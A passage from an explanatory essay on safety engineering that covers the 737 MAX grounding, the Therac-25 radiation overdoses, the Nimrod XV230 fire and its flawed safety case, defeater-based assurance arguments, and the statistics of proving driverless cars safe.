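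Canada grounded the aircraft on the morning of March 13. Its transport minister, Marc Garneau, said satellite tracking data now showed a similarity between the two flights that was not conclusive but crossed a threshold. The FAA followed a few hours later, citing the refined satellite data and new evidence from the wreckage indicating that the aircraft's tail had been set to push the nose down.

The FAA already knew before the second crash that the MAX had a dangerous flaw, and it had estimated that the flaw would cause another fatal crash. The second crash came about three months after that estimate, far sooner than the FAA expected. This weakens the case for waiting for more data before grounding the MAX, though the FAA had reasons to be cautious. Aircraft sometimes crash for unrelated reasons, and grounding a whole model whenever two accidents look alike would sometimes strand passengers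 and bankrupt airlines unnecessarily. A regulator that always says it acts on data is also harder to pressure. But if the flight recorders had shown a different cause, a temporary grounding would have disrupted airlines for a few days.

Data from the recorders later confirmed that MCAS had activated on both flights. The grounding order shifted the burden of proof to Boeing, which had to satisfy the FAA before the MAX could fly again. The FAA lifted the order twenty months later, on November 18, 2020, after Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors instead of relying on one.

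## The Therac-25 radiation machine: repairing one fault at a time

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again after Boeing repaired the flaw behind both crashes. The safety gained from such a repair depends on what else is wrong with the system. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), redesigned a switch after the second overdose and told hospitals to disable a key after the fifth, but another overdose followed each of these changes.

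No official body investigated the whole series of accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed them from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, which is still the standard account.

### A machine that relied on its software

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, it fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong at a target that produced X-rays, and a filter evened out and greatly weakened the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. It also had a third position, with a mirror and an ordinary light, which the operator used to line up the patient while the beam was off. The strong beam could burn through the patient in less than a second if it came on with the turntable in the wrong position.

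AECL's earlier machine, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that physically prevent a machine from running in a dangerous state. In the Therac-25, AECL left many of these out and relied on software to check the turntable. In its 1983 safety analysis, which Leveson describes in *Medical Devices*, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining the figure. Although software design errors are present from the start, AECL left programming errors out of the analysis on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out.

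AECL only had to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the machine was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, rather than prove that the new design was safe. Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada.

### The first two overdoses and the switch repair

On June 3, 1985, a 61-year-old woman at a cancer centre in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" during treatment and told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician said this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated that she had received at least one dose of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal dose is about 200. Still asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers answered that it could not. The patient sued in November, but AECL did not investigate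 or change anything.

On July 26 a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and did so again after each stop until the machine locked itself on the fifth. The patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer that November. Had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation.

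This time the clinic reported an apparent radiation injury, and AECL sent an engineer. AECL could not reproduce the malfunction, but it suspected one of the three small switches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer. A single broken connection could make their combined signal ambiguous. AECL changed the design so that the computer could determine the position even if one switch failed, and it added a software check on the turntable's movement. It then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement in safety of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of at least 100,000. Yet in its final report to the FDA, AECL wrote that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident".

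These two statements are hard to reconcile. Even a perfect repair would remove only the risk that came from the switch, so for the repair to make the machine 100,000 times safer, the switch would have to account for at least 99.999% of the risk. If AECL had been 90% sure that the switch was the whole problem, and thought there was a 10% chance that the danger lay entirely elsewhere, it should have expected a tenth of the old risk to remain. The machine would then have been ten times safer at best. Leveson and Turner guess that AECL took the chance of a switch failing, typically about 1 in 100,000, and combined it with the other safeguards. That figure would leave out the software, which they think probably caused the Hamilton overdose.

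A later article, *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), goes further and rejects such probabilities altogether for systems that contain software. In every software accident Leveson had studied over 30 years, somebody had used a risk calculation to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen. This is a serious warning, but people who study accidents rarely see the calculations that turned out to be right. Even without a probability estimate, someone still has to decide whether the risk is small enough. AECL's figure was flawed because it ignored the possibility that AECL had repaired the wrong thing.

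Others asked for a more general remedy. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to measure the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install one. The regulator also wanted the machine to shut down fully after certain malfunctions, so that operators could not continue by pressing a key. AECL did not install the device, but it reduced the number of times an operator could continue this way from five to three.

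### Three more overdoses

The hospital in Yakima, Washington, received the new switch design in September 1985. In December a patient there developed a striped red burn on her hip. The staff suspected her heating pad, but they X-rayed it and found that its wires did not match the stripes. In January they wrote to AECL, which replied with two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury. AECL also said there had apparently been no similar injuries to other patients, although it knew about the injury in Hamilton and the Georgia patient had sued the company three months earlier. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown, and AECL made no changes.

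Yakima's physicist later explained that AECL's claim of a five-order-of-magnitude improvement in safety had kept the staff from suspecting an overdose. Under Bayes' rule, anyone who believed that figure would need evidence 100,000 times as strong as before to conclude that the machine was at fault. The claim made the next counterexample much easier to dismiss, even though the machine was not much safer.

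The East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 over two years without a serious accident. On March 21, 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, moved the cursor up and corrected the mistake. The machine started, then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose reading that was far too low. The operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. He died five months later.

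Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled AECL staff saying that they knew of no other overexposures. The engineers suggested an electrical fault. An outside firm found none, so the hospital put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and the machine burned the face of another patient, who died on May 1.

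Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. With practice, they could produce Malfunction 54 at will by editing quickly. AECL could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the edits had to be fast. AECL then measured a dose of 25,000 rads on its own machine. Leveson and Turner think that without Hager it might have taken even longer to understand the software.

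The cause was a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on the order in which two parts of a program run. One part read what the operator typed while another set up the machine. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds, and for most of that time the program did not detect changes to the prescription. If the operator changed X-ray to electron and returned to the bottom of the screen within those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray settings. Slower typing would not have triggered the fault, so the tests AECL's engineers had been running had almost no chance of catching it.

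On April 15 AECL told hospitals to stop using the up-arrow key, remove its cap and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger. On May 2 the agency declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it. AECL's first plan, in June, included a software repair and a new circuit to shut off the beam if it detected a single pulse that was too strong. In September AECL wrote that the plan improved safety "by many orders of magnitude". The FDA asked for missing details, and hospitals continued to treat patients while the two sides exchanged documents.

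### A counter that returned to zero

On January 17, 1987, an operator at Yakima set the turntable to its mirror position to line up a patient, then gave the command to return it to the treatment position. The beam came on with the mirror still in place. The patient was supposed to receive 86 rads in total and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He had terminal cancer and died in April from complications of the overdose.

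This accident had a different cause from the editing fault. While the machine waited for the operator's command, the program repeated a set-up routine hundreds of times, adding one to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. But the counter was a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator had given the command just as the counter returned to zero. If a command had a 1 in 256 chance of arriving on such a pass, a tester would have needed about 770 tries to have a 95% chance of exposing the fault. AECL repaired it by setting the counter to a fixed number instead of adding to it.

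An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this accident, but nobody had installed them yet. They included the circuit that would shut off the beam if it was too strong, whatever the cause. So this overdose is evidence against delaying repairs, as well as against fixing only one fault at a time.

The FDA now stopped trying to judge the machine one fault at a time. In an internal memorandum that Leveson and Turner quote, a senior official wrote that it was "impossible" for the agency to find every way the software could fail. The official expected the plan to correct the Tyler faults but was not confident in the system as a whole. In February the FDA told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment until AECL had completed an approved plan, including a hardware interlock on the turntable. Canada's government went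 further, requiring AECL either to supply instructions that would guarantee safe operation or to tell hospitals that they could not operate the machine safely.

The default was now to stop using the machine, and AECL had to prove it was safe. The drawback was that cancer patients needed the treatment, so the FDA allowed hospitals to make exceptions when a patient's need outweighed the risk. But requiring proof also produced information that the accidents had not. That June, a new safety analysis by AECL identified four potentially hazardous parts of the machine that even the fourth revision of the company's plan did not cover, including those that spread the beam and shut it off.

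### Why the interlocks mattered more than either fault

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre at the University of Chicago, wondered whether the centre's Therac-20 had the same problem. The machine had blown fuses and tripped circuit breakers ever since the centre acquired it, sometimes three times a week when new students arrived and then not at all for months. Borger found that the students were making unusual corrections at the keyboard, and that some of these triggered the same fault that had killed two patients in Texas. On the Therac-20, independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the only damage was a blown fuse.

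A software repair fixes only a known fault, but an interlock protects patients against faults that nobody has found yet. An interlock is also easier to check. AECL could test whether a circuit shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse by subjecting it to excessive pulses, but to show that no software error can deliver an overdose, it would have had to examine every sequence and timing of commands.

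Interlocks can fail, and the FDA questioned whether the sensor AECL proposed for the turntable was reliable enough. A circuit that detects strong pulses also does not prevent doses that are too low, and Therac-25 users had complained of treatments that were 10% to 30% too weak. Edward Miller, an FDA official who worked on the case, wrote in 1987 that further software errors would not be a surprise, but he was confident that the new hardware and software protections would prevent another catastrophe. That claim was narrower than AECL's earlier assurances and had much better evidence behind it.

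### What one repair is worth

How much a repair achieves depends on how often the fault would have caused trouble. In 1984 Edward Adams published a study of how often customers ran into faults in IBM's software. As Hatton summarises the results, about 2% of the faults caused most of the failures, while a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. IBM could learn about such rare faults only because it had so many customers. If 5,000 customers run the same program, one of them will meet a given 5,000-year fault about once a year.

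Rare faults matter when there are many of them. Suppose a machine has 1,000 faults, and each causes a failure once in 5,000 years on average. Together they cause 0.2 failures a year, or one every five years. After a failure, engineers find the fault responsible and repair it perfectly. The remaining 999 faults cause 0.1998 failures a year, so the average wait for the next failure has grown by less than two days. If the engineers repair one fault after each failure, they will need about 3,500 years to halve the failure rate.

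Suppose they install an independent interlock that works 999 times out of 1,000. Dangerous failures would fall from one every five years to one every 5,000 years, the same reduction as repairing all but one of the faults.

But if a single fault accounts for 90% of those 0.2 failures a year, repairing it lengthens the average wait for a failure from five years to fifty. The engineers can't tell which kind of machine they have from the date of the first failure, but they might be able to from later ones. Several failures with the same cause suggest that one fault dominates, while a different cause each time suggests that many remain. The evidence from the Therac-25 was mixed. Both Tyler overdoses came from the editing fault, so that repair was well worth making, but the second Yakima overdose had a new cause.

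Repairs can also introduce faults, as Adams noted. In the example with 1,000 faults, suppose that each repair has a 1% chance of creating a new fault that causes a failure once every ten years. On average, a repair would then add five times as much risk as it removed. A repair therefore needs its own evidence, and a safe record from before the change is weaker evidence about the machine afterwards. When AECL submitted test results for its editing repair in 1987, an FDA reviewer pointed out that the results showed the repair did not work. AECL answered that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

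Adams concluded that once a product had been in use long enough, a typical customer would do better to wait for a fault to cause trouble than to install every available repair in advance. This is good advice for most office software but much worse advice for a machine whose next failure may kill someone.

### When learning from failure works

Leveson and Turner conclude that repairing each software flaw as it was found did not make the Therac-25 safe, because "there will always be another bug". As a general rule, this is too pessimistic. Plenty of software is useful and safe enough despite its remaining bugs, and people have made many technologies safer by correcting what went wrong. Some make the same argument about AI. Adams's figures also support this approach. If 2% of the faults cause most of the failures, those faults will tend to show up early, and repairing them will prevent most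 of the failures.

According to Leveson, the US Navy had been losing a submarine every three years on average before the *Thresher* sank in 1963. It then set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE, and in the following 54 years it lost no submarine that the programme had certified. At the old rate it would have lost about eighteen. Other improvements in submarines may explain some of the change, but it is too large to put down to luck. The loss of the *Thresher* led the Navy to do more than repair whatever had sunk it. The Navy also raised the standard of proof for decisions about a submarine's safety, requiring verifiable evidence from observations, measurements or tests.

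Repairing faults one by one can be enough if failures are frequent, people survive them, the manufacturer hears about them, and a few faults account for most of the risk. Frequent failures expose faults quickly only if somebody investigates them. The Therac-25 malfunctioned constantly. One clinic saw about 40 low-dose-rate warnings on some days, and operators learned to ignore them because they had always been harmless. The failures in Chicago were also frequent and harmless, but nobody traced them to the software until patients had died elsewhere.

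A US government study found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving medical devices in hospitals. American law did not require hospitals to report such incidents until 1990. AECL, which did have to report them, told the hospitals in Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no similar injuries, so each hospital treated its own case as isolated and unexplained.

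The Therac-25's users began to organise in 1986 and compared their problems in a newsletter. At a meeting in March 1987 they reviewed all six accidents with AECL and the regulators, and listed the changes they wanted in order of priority. According to a Canadian official who took part, everyone reached agreement in a single day.

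## The Nimrod aircraft: a written safety argument that failed

Regulators learned most about the Therac-25 when they stopped asking about individual faults and made AECL account for the whole machine. A safety case is a written account of this kind, prepared from the outset, and someone other than the operator decides whether to accept it. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need one before they can go into service. The Royal Air Force (RAF) had a safety case for the Nimrod, a patrol and reconnaissance aircraft, but it relied on a fire-suppression system that did not exist. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard.

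### Piper Alpha and the duty to argue

On July 6, 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Until then, every British offshore operator had followed the same rigid regulations, and inspectors had checked compliance (*Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1991). An operator could obey every regulation and still have a danger on its platform that the regulations did not mention.

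Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, wanted each operator to identify the hazards of its own platform and show how it would control them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says that regulations implementing this took effect in May 1993. An installation could now operate only if the regulator had accepted its safety case. All operators had complied by November 1995, according to Baily (1996) in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*.

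Safety cases existed before Piper Alpha, as British nuclear law had required them since 1965. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard gave them a more explicit structure, building on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on argument. A typical safety case now starts from the claim that a system is acceptably safe, divides that claim into smaller ones about particular hazards, and supports each with evidence such as test results.

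Cullen thought a safety case should be written partly for the operator. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* quotes his view that it is how an operator "demonstrates to itself" that its activities are safe. But in a later inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, Cullen heard that railway companies were paying consultants to write their safety cases. A senior railway inspector told him that this was "completely ineffective".

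### Fuel and a hot pipe

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss of XV230 for the defence secretary, and the government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary, which traces the accident to three design decisions. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted the Nimrod with a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air for starting the engines. British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning unit to the duct in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. The duct ran through a compartment next to a fuel tank, which engineers called a dry bay because it was not supposed to contain fuel. But fuel could get into the bay and touch pipes at about 400°C.

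*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes XV230's last minutes. Within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling from a tanker, the crew received a fire warning and a smoke warning almost simultaneously. The crew, who had no way of reaching the fire, sent a Mayday call and turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet.

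Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so investigators had to infer the cause. Haddon-Cave thought fuel had most likely overflowed through a relief valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped into the bay. A leak from a fuel coupling was the next most likely source. If the fuel did come from the valve, every part of the aircraft was working as designed. XV230 may therefore have had no broken part to find, whereas AECL could look for a faulty switch or a bad line of code in the Therac-25.

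### Four years of paperwork

From September 2002, British regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun in April 2001. It continued until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, which had absorbed the original manufacturers, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod carried out the last, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was supposed to provide independent advice.

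BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning that they needed further work, and 30% "unclassified", meaning that nobody had rated the risk. The danger of a fire around the cross-feed duct (Hazard H73 in the safety case) was both open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately concealed how many hazards remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later rated H73 as "tolerable", a rating Haddon-Cave thought was plainly wrong.

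In November 2004, while this was going on, the duct supplying the air-conditioning unit burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave wrote that this should have been a "wake up call".

The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have corrected many of the errors, but few of those at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, knew the safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, gave full access to it. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazards and prevented the accident.

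### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought the work was poor mainly because nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", since it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were writing down something they already knew.

The flying record was much weaker evidence than it looked. Flights by aircraft without permanent refuelling equipment provided no evidence of whether that equipment was safe, so at most about the last sixteen years of the record were relevant to the accident that destroyed XV230. The RAF was also flying an ageing fleet harder, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The record was not especially good either. The Military Aviation Authority lists three earlier losses, including a Nimrod whose crew had to ditch after a series of failures punctured a fuel tank and started a fire that nobody could put out.

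The assumption did so much damage because the people who held it also had to prove it. Someone who has to show that an aircraft is safe will look for facts that support that conclusion, and there are always some. They have little reason to look for facts that would force their employer to redesign the aircraft. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, described the "apologetic safety case", in which the writer explains that a part "doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". Haddon-Cave called military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people who wrote them argued that equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.

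By Bayes' rule, such a document is very weak evidence of safety. Suppose every safe aircraft and 95% of aircraft with a fatal flaw would get a reassuring safety case. A regulator who put the probability of such a flaw at 20% should then lower it only to 19% after reading one. Another thousand pages of the same kind would hardly change that estimate.

BAE Systems and the ministry formally had the burden of proof, but they did not have to meet it to keep the Nimrod flying, so leaving a hazard open was easier than resolving it. The aircraft had been flying since 1969 and continued to fly while 40% of its hazards were open. An oil company, by contrast, could not operate its platform without an accepted safety case.

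### Leveson's criticism and the defenders' reply

Nancy Leveson, whose work on the Therac-25 appears above, thinks the format is partly to blame. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who write one are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and believe evidence for what they already think. Leveson thinks engineers always try to build safe systems and to convince themselves that they have, and that safety specialists are useful because they try to show that the system is unsafe. She has also suggested that regulators who read these arguments come to think like the people who wrote them. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

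Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop Britain's offshore regime after Piper Alpha, accepts much of this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. But he replies that the British and Australian regimes rely on a well-qualified regulator to challenge the operator's argument, and that Leveson gives this too little attention. Detailed rules do not avoid the problem either, since they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe. Leveson cites the safety record of American nuclear submarines. Wilkinson answers that one navy with a few similar classes of submarine can write detailed rules for them, while offshore installations differ too much for one set of rules to suit them all.

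In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on the System Safety Mailing List, another safety specialist, Peter Ladkin, asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft did not suffer from the bias "in spades" if it was such a problem. A post in another thread on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems. The Boeing 737 MAX suggests that civil certifiers do suffer from the bias, since they also let through an untested assumption about how pilots would react. So the bias is probably real, as Leveson says, but abolishing safety cases would not get rid of it.

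The Nimrod accident is weak evidence against safety cases that someone independent reads, but better evidence that a law requiring a safety case cannot ensure that anyone will read it. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, and *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) calls them invaluable when people use them properly. He had recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter, writing them in-house, and giving aircrew and maintenance staff a major part in the work. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid had similarly suggested arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe.

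In response, the government set up an independent Military Aviation Authority (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The authority still uses the term "safety case" instead of the new name, and it admits in its manual that too many safety cases are merely stores of evidence with no coherent argument.

### Arguing by removing doubts

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed a method called eliminative argumentation, which makes Leveson's opposite goal part of the argument. For example, someone who claims that a lamp will light when they press the switch could press it a hundred times and report a hundred successes. They could instead list the reasons it might fail, such as a dead bulb, a broken wire or a power cut, and check each one. Checking these gives them a reason to expect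 the lamp to light next time, and they know what to check if it does not.

To write a safety case, engineers start with a claim and list every reason anyone can think of for doubting it. These reasons, called defeaters, are of three kinds. The first is a way the claim itself could be false, such as "unless the fuel leaks". The second is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as an inspection that predates a modification to the aircraft. The third is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, since the claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate. The engineers then look for evidence that eliminates each defeater, though new evidence can have defeaters of its own, and they record the defeaters that remain.

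Confidence in the claim depends on how many of its defeaters (reasons to doubt it) the author has eliminated. Goodenough and colleagues write 3|5 for three out of five. This is not the probability that the claim is true. Adding a new doubt changes 3|5 to 3|6, which visibly weakens the argument until somebody deals with the doubt.

From 2020 onwards, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a related approach called Assurance 2.0. They want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims are. If the smaller claims are not quite enough, the author has to state the missing assumption and defend it. Evidence should also help show whether a claim is true or false. A report that engineers would have written whether or not the insulation was sound fails this test.

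Bloomfield and Rushby also say that work on the case can stop when a thorough search has left no doubt that could plausibly change the decision. Small doubts may remain if the author records them and somebody judges their consequences acceptable.

These methods also put some burden on the critic, who can't just say that something might go wrong. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) explains that under Assurance 2.0 a challenge needs a stated reason and premises, because otherwise nobody can evaluate or answer it.

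### Hazard H73 as a claim with its defeaters

The Nimrod case shows what the method could have achieved. The claim to test would be that a fire in the dry bay will not destroy the aircraft in flight. The Military Aviation Authority's manual compares what the safety case stated with the real condition of the fleet, and that comparison is enough to reconstruct five defeaters, or reasons to doubt the claim.

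| Support in the safety case | Reason for doubt | What a check would have found |
|---|---|---|
| The duct carries hot air only while the engines start. | Crews may use it at other times. | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight for air conditioning. |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside. | The insulation may be incomplete or worn. | It had gaps, some sections had none, and some was in poor condition. |
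| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours. | Maintenance records may show more leaks. | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006. |
| The safety case did not identify the danger from the relief valve. | Fuel may reach the bay from outside. | Fuel had already escaped from the valve during refuelling and re-entered the aircraft further back. |
| A system detects and suppresses fires in the bay. | The bay may not have one. | It had neither detection nor suppression. |

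The score would have been 0|5. If the leak rate was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours a year, or about 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously. Discovering any of this required no advanced mathematics or experimental rig. A mechanic with a torch could have checked the bay for insulation and a fire-suppression system, and any crew member could have said when the duct was hot.

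The false statement about fire suppression probably did the most harm. It made the other doubts seem less important, because there is less reason to worry about how a fire might start if an extinguisher will put it out.

An engineer can eliminate a defeater by finding evidence against it or by changing the aircraft or how it is used. On the Nimrod, the evidence supported the defeaters, so only a change would have worked. The RAF could have stopped using the duct in flight, which would have removed the source of ignition. That would have been worth far more than proving that the couplings never leaked, since fuel could still have come from the relief valve. Yet either step could raise the score by one point, so the score is a poor measure of risk, even though the list of defeaters is a good guide to what to check.

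### Can the list be complete?

An author can make a list of possibilities logically complete by keeping it vague, as in "either fuel reaches the hot duct or it does not". But somebody still has to list the ways fuel could get there, and a list that covers only leaking couplings omits the relief valve. Adding "unless we have missed something" does not help much, because no test can rule that possibility out.

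A complete search is realistic for some hazards because a compartment has a finite number of pipes, seams and openings, and an inspector can check each of them. A complete search is much harder for software, or for a hazard that depends on what people do.

Engineers can sometimes estimate how many hazards have been missed by comparing two separate searches. Suppose two teams examine the same aircraft separately. One finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so if it also found about half of all the hazards, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five.

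This calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is about equally easy to find. Two teams that already believe the aircraft is safe will tend to overlook the same hazards. Their lists will then overlap heavily, making the estimate of undiscovered hazards too low. It therefore helps if at least one team wants to find problems.

Bloomfield and Rushby's stopping rule lets a search end once it has been thorough and has found nothing else that matters, even if the list may be incomplete. This seems the best anyone can do for a complicated system. But the rule is only as reliable as the search, and BAE Systems could have applied it in 2004 and stopped searching.

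### Recent work on defeaters

Usman Gohar and colleagues at Iowa State University have tried to make the search more systematic. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), they reviewed 20 years of published work and sorted the defeaters they found into seven broad categories, which reviewers could use as a checklist. A checklist helps reviewers remember familiar problems but is less likely to help them find new ones.

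*Defeater Cards* (2026) covers what happens after somebody raises a doubt, or defeater, about a safety case. Gohar and colleagues drew on 46 papers to identify 16 things that a record of a defeater should contain, including who raised it, which version of the system it concerns, how serious it is, what risk remains after the remedy and what would prompt another review. In one example, a safety case claims that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is unexpected turbulence higher up. The researchers applied the cards to two systems but have not yet tested whether reviewers who use them catch more problems.

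A card for H73 would have required somebody to write and sign an explanation of why a possible explosion was tolerable. That might have been embarrassing enough to make a difference. But H73 was already listed as open, and the people responsible for reading the list did not read it properly. A stricter rule, such as grounding the aircraft if a potentially catastrophic hazard stayed open beyond a fixed date, would probably have done more.

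Language models can propose defeaters quickly. *CoDefeater* (2024), from the same group, tested this on two systems and found that a model could suggest both defeaters experts already knew about and plausible new ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, and one given the Nimrod safety case today could very likely generate all the questions in the table, but somebody would still have to open the bay and look. Models can also produce far more doubts than anyone has time to check. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases already gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and adding hundreds of model-generated entries would make this worse.

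### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers want to go beyond lists and calculate how confident a reader should be in the main claim. They assign a number to each piece of evidence and combine the numbers step by step. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve such proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The inventors had seldom tested their techniques with experiments or historical cases, and usually presented one example in which the answer looked reasonable. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and found that every technique could give implausible answers.

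Suppose a technique averages the confidence in twenty equally important statements. Nineteen have a confidence of 95%, and the last, that the bay has a fire-suppression system, is known to be false and so has a confidence of zero. The average is still about 90%. A different formula might handle this example correctly, but no formula could have corrected the Nimrod safety case if someone had entered a high confidence for a system that was not there.

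Numbers can still be useful. Comparing a measured leak rate with the maintenance records, for example, would have exposed one of the worst errors. Problems arise when people turn their own impressions into numbers that look like measurements.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found hardly any serious research on whether the money and effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. All three work on safety cases at York, so they had no obvious motive to say so. The main study they found relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and they describe reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

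Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. But the figures he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety-case regime began, so they cannot show what it changed. Records of minor injuries do not help much either, because they are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Disasters are too rare for a count of them to show whether the regime worked. An industry that averages one every 20 years has a 37% chance of going 20 years without one, even if a new law has no effect.

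Somewhat better evidence supports a weaker claim, that writing a safety case helps people find hazards. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review by the Vectra Group, which found good support for the view that the offshore regulations had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Opinions on the cost were more divided, and in one or two instances the expense could reportedly make continued operation uneconomic.

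Safety cases have spread anyway. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists international standards that recommend them for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste, and AI companies have begun to publish safety arguments about their models. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety methods have no better evidence behind them, so it is more useful to compare safety cases with a specific alternative, such as detailed rules. Consultancy fees for the Nimrod's second safety case exceeded £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. That money could have paid for many inspections, but nobody knows whether they would have prevented more fires than the safety case did.

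## Driverless cars: what miles without a death can show

Oil platforms explode too rarely for anyone to judge a safety regime by counting disasters, but cars crash every day. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and more than 30,000 of them die in crashes. A company could in principle drive its driverless cars until they had a record to compare with that of human drivers. In the United States it can usually do this on public roads. Federal law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects afterwards. California is stricter and requires a permit before a car may drive with nobody at the wheel.

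### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean run, a tester can rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and so

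*p* ≈ 3/*n*

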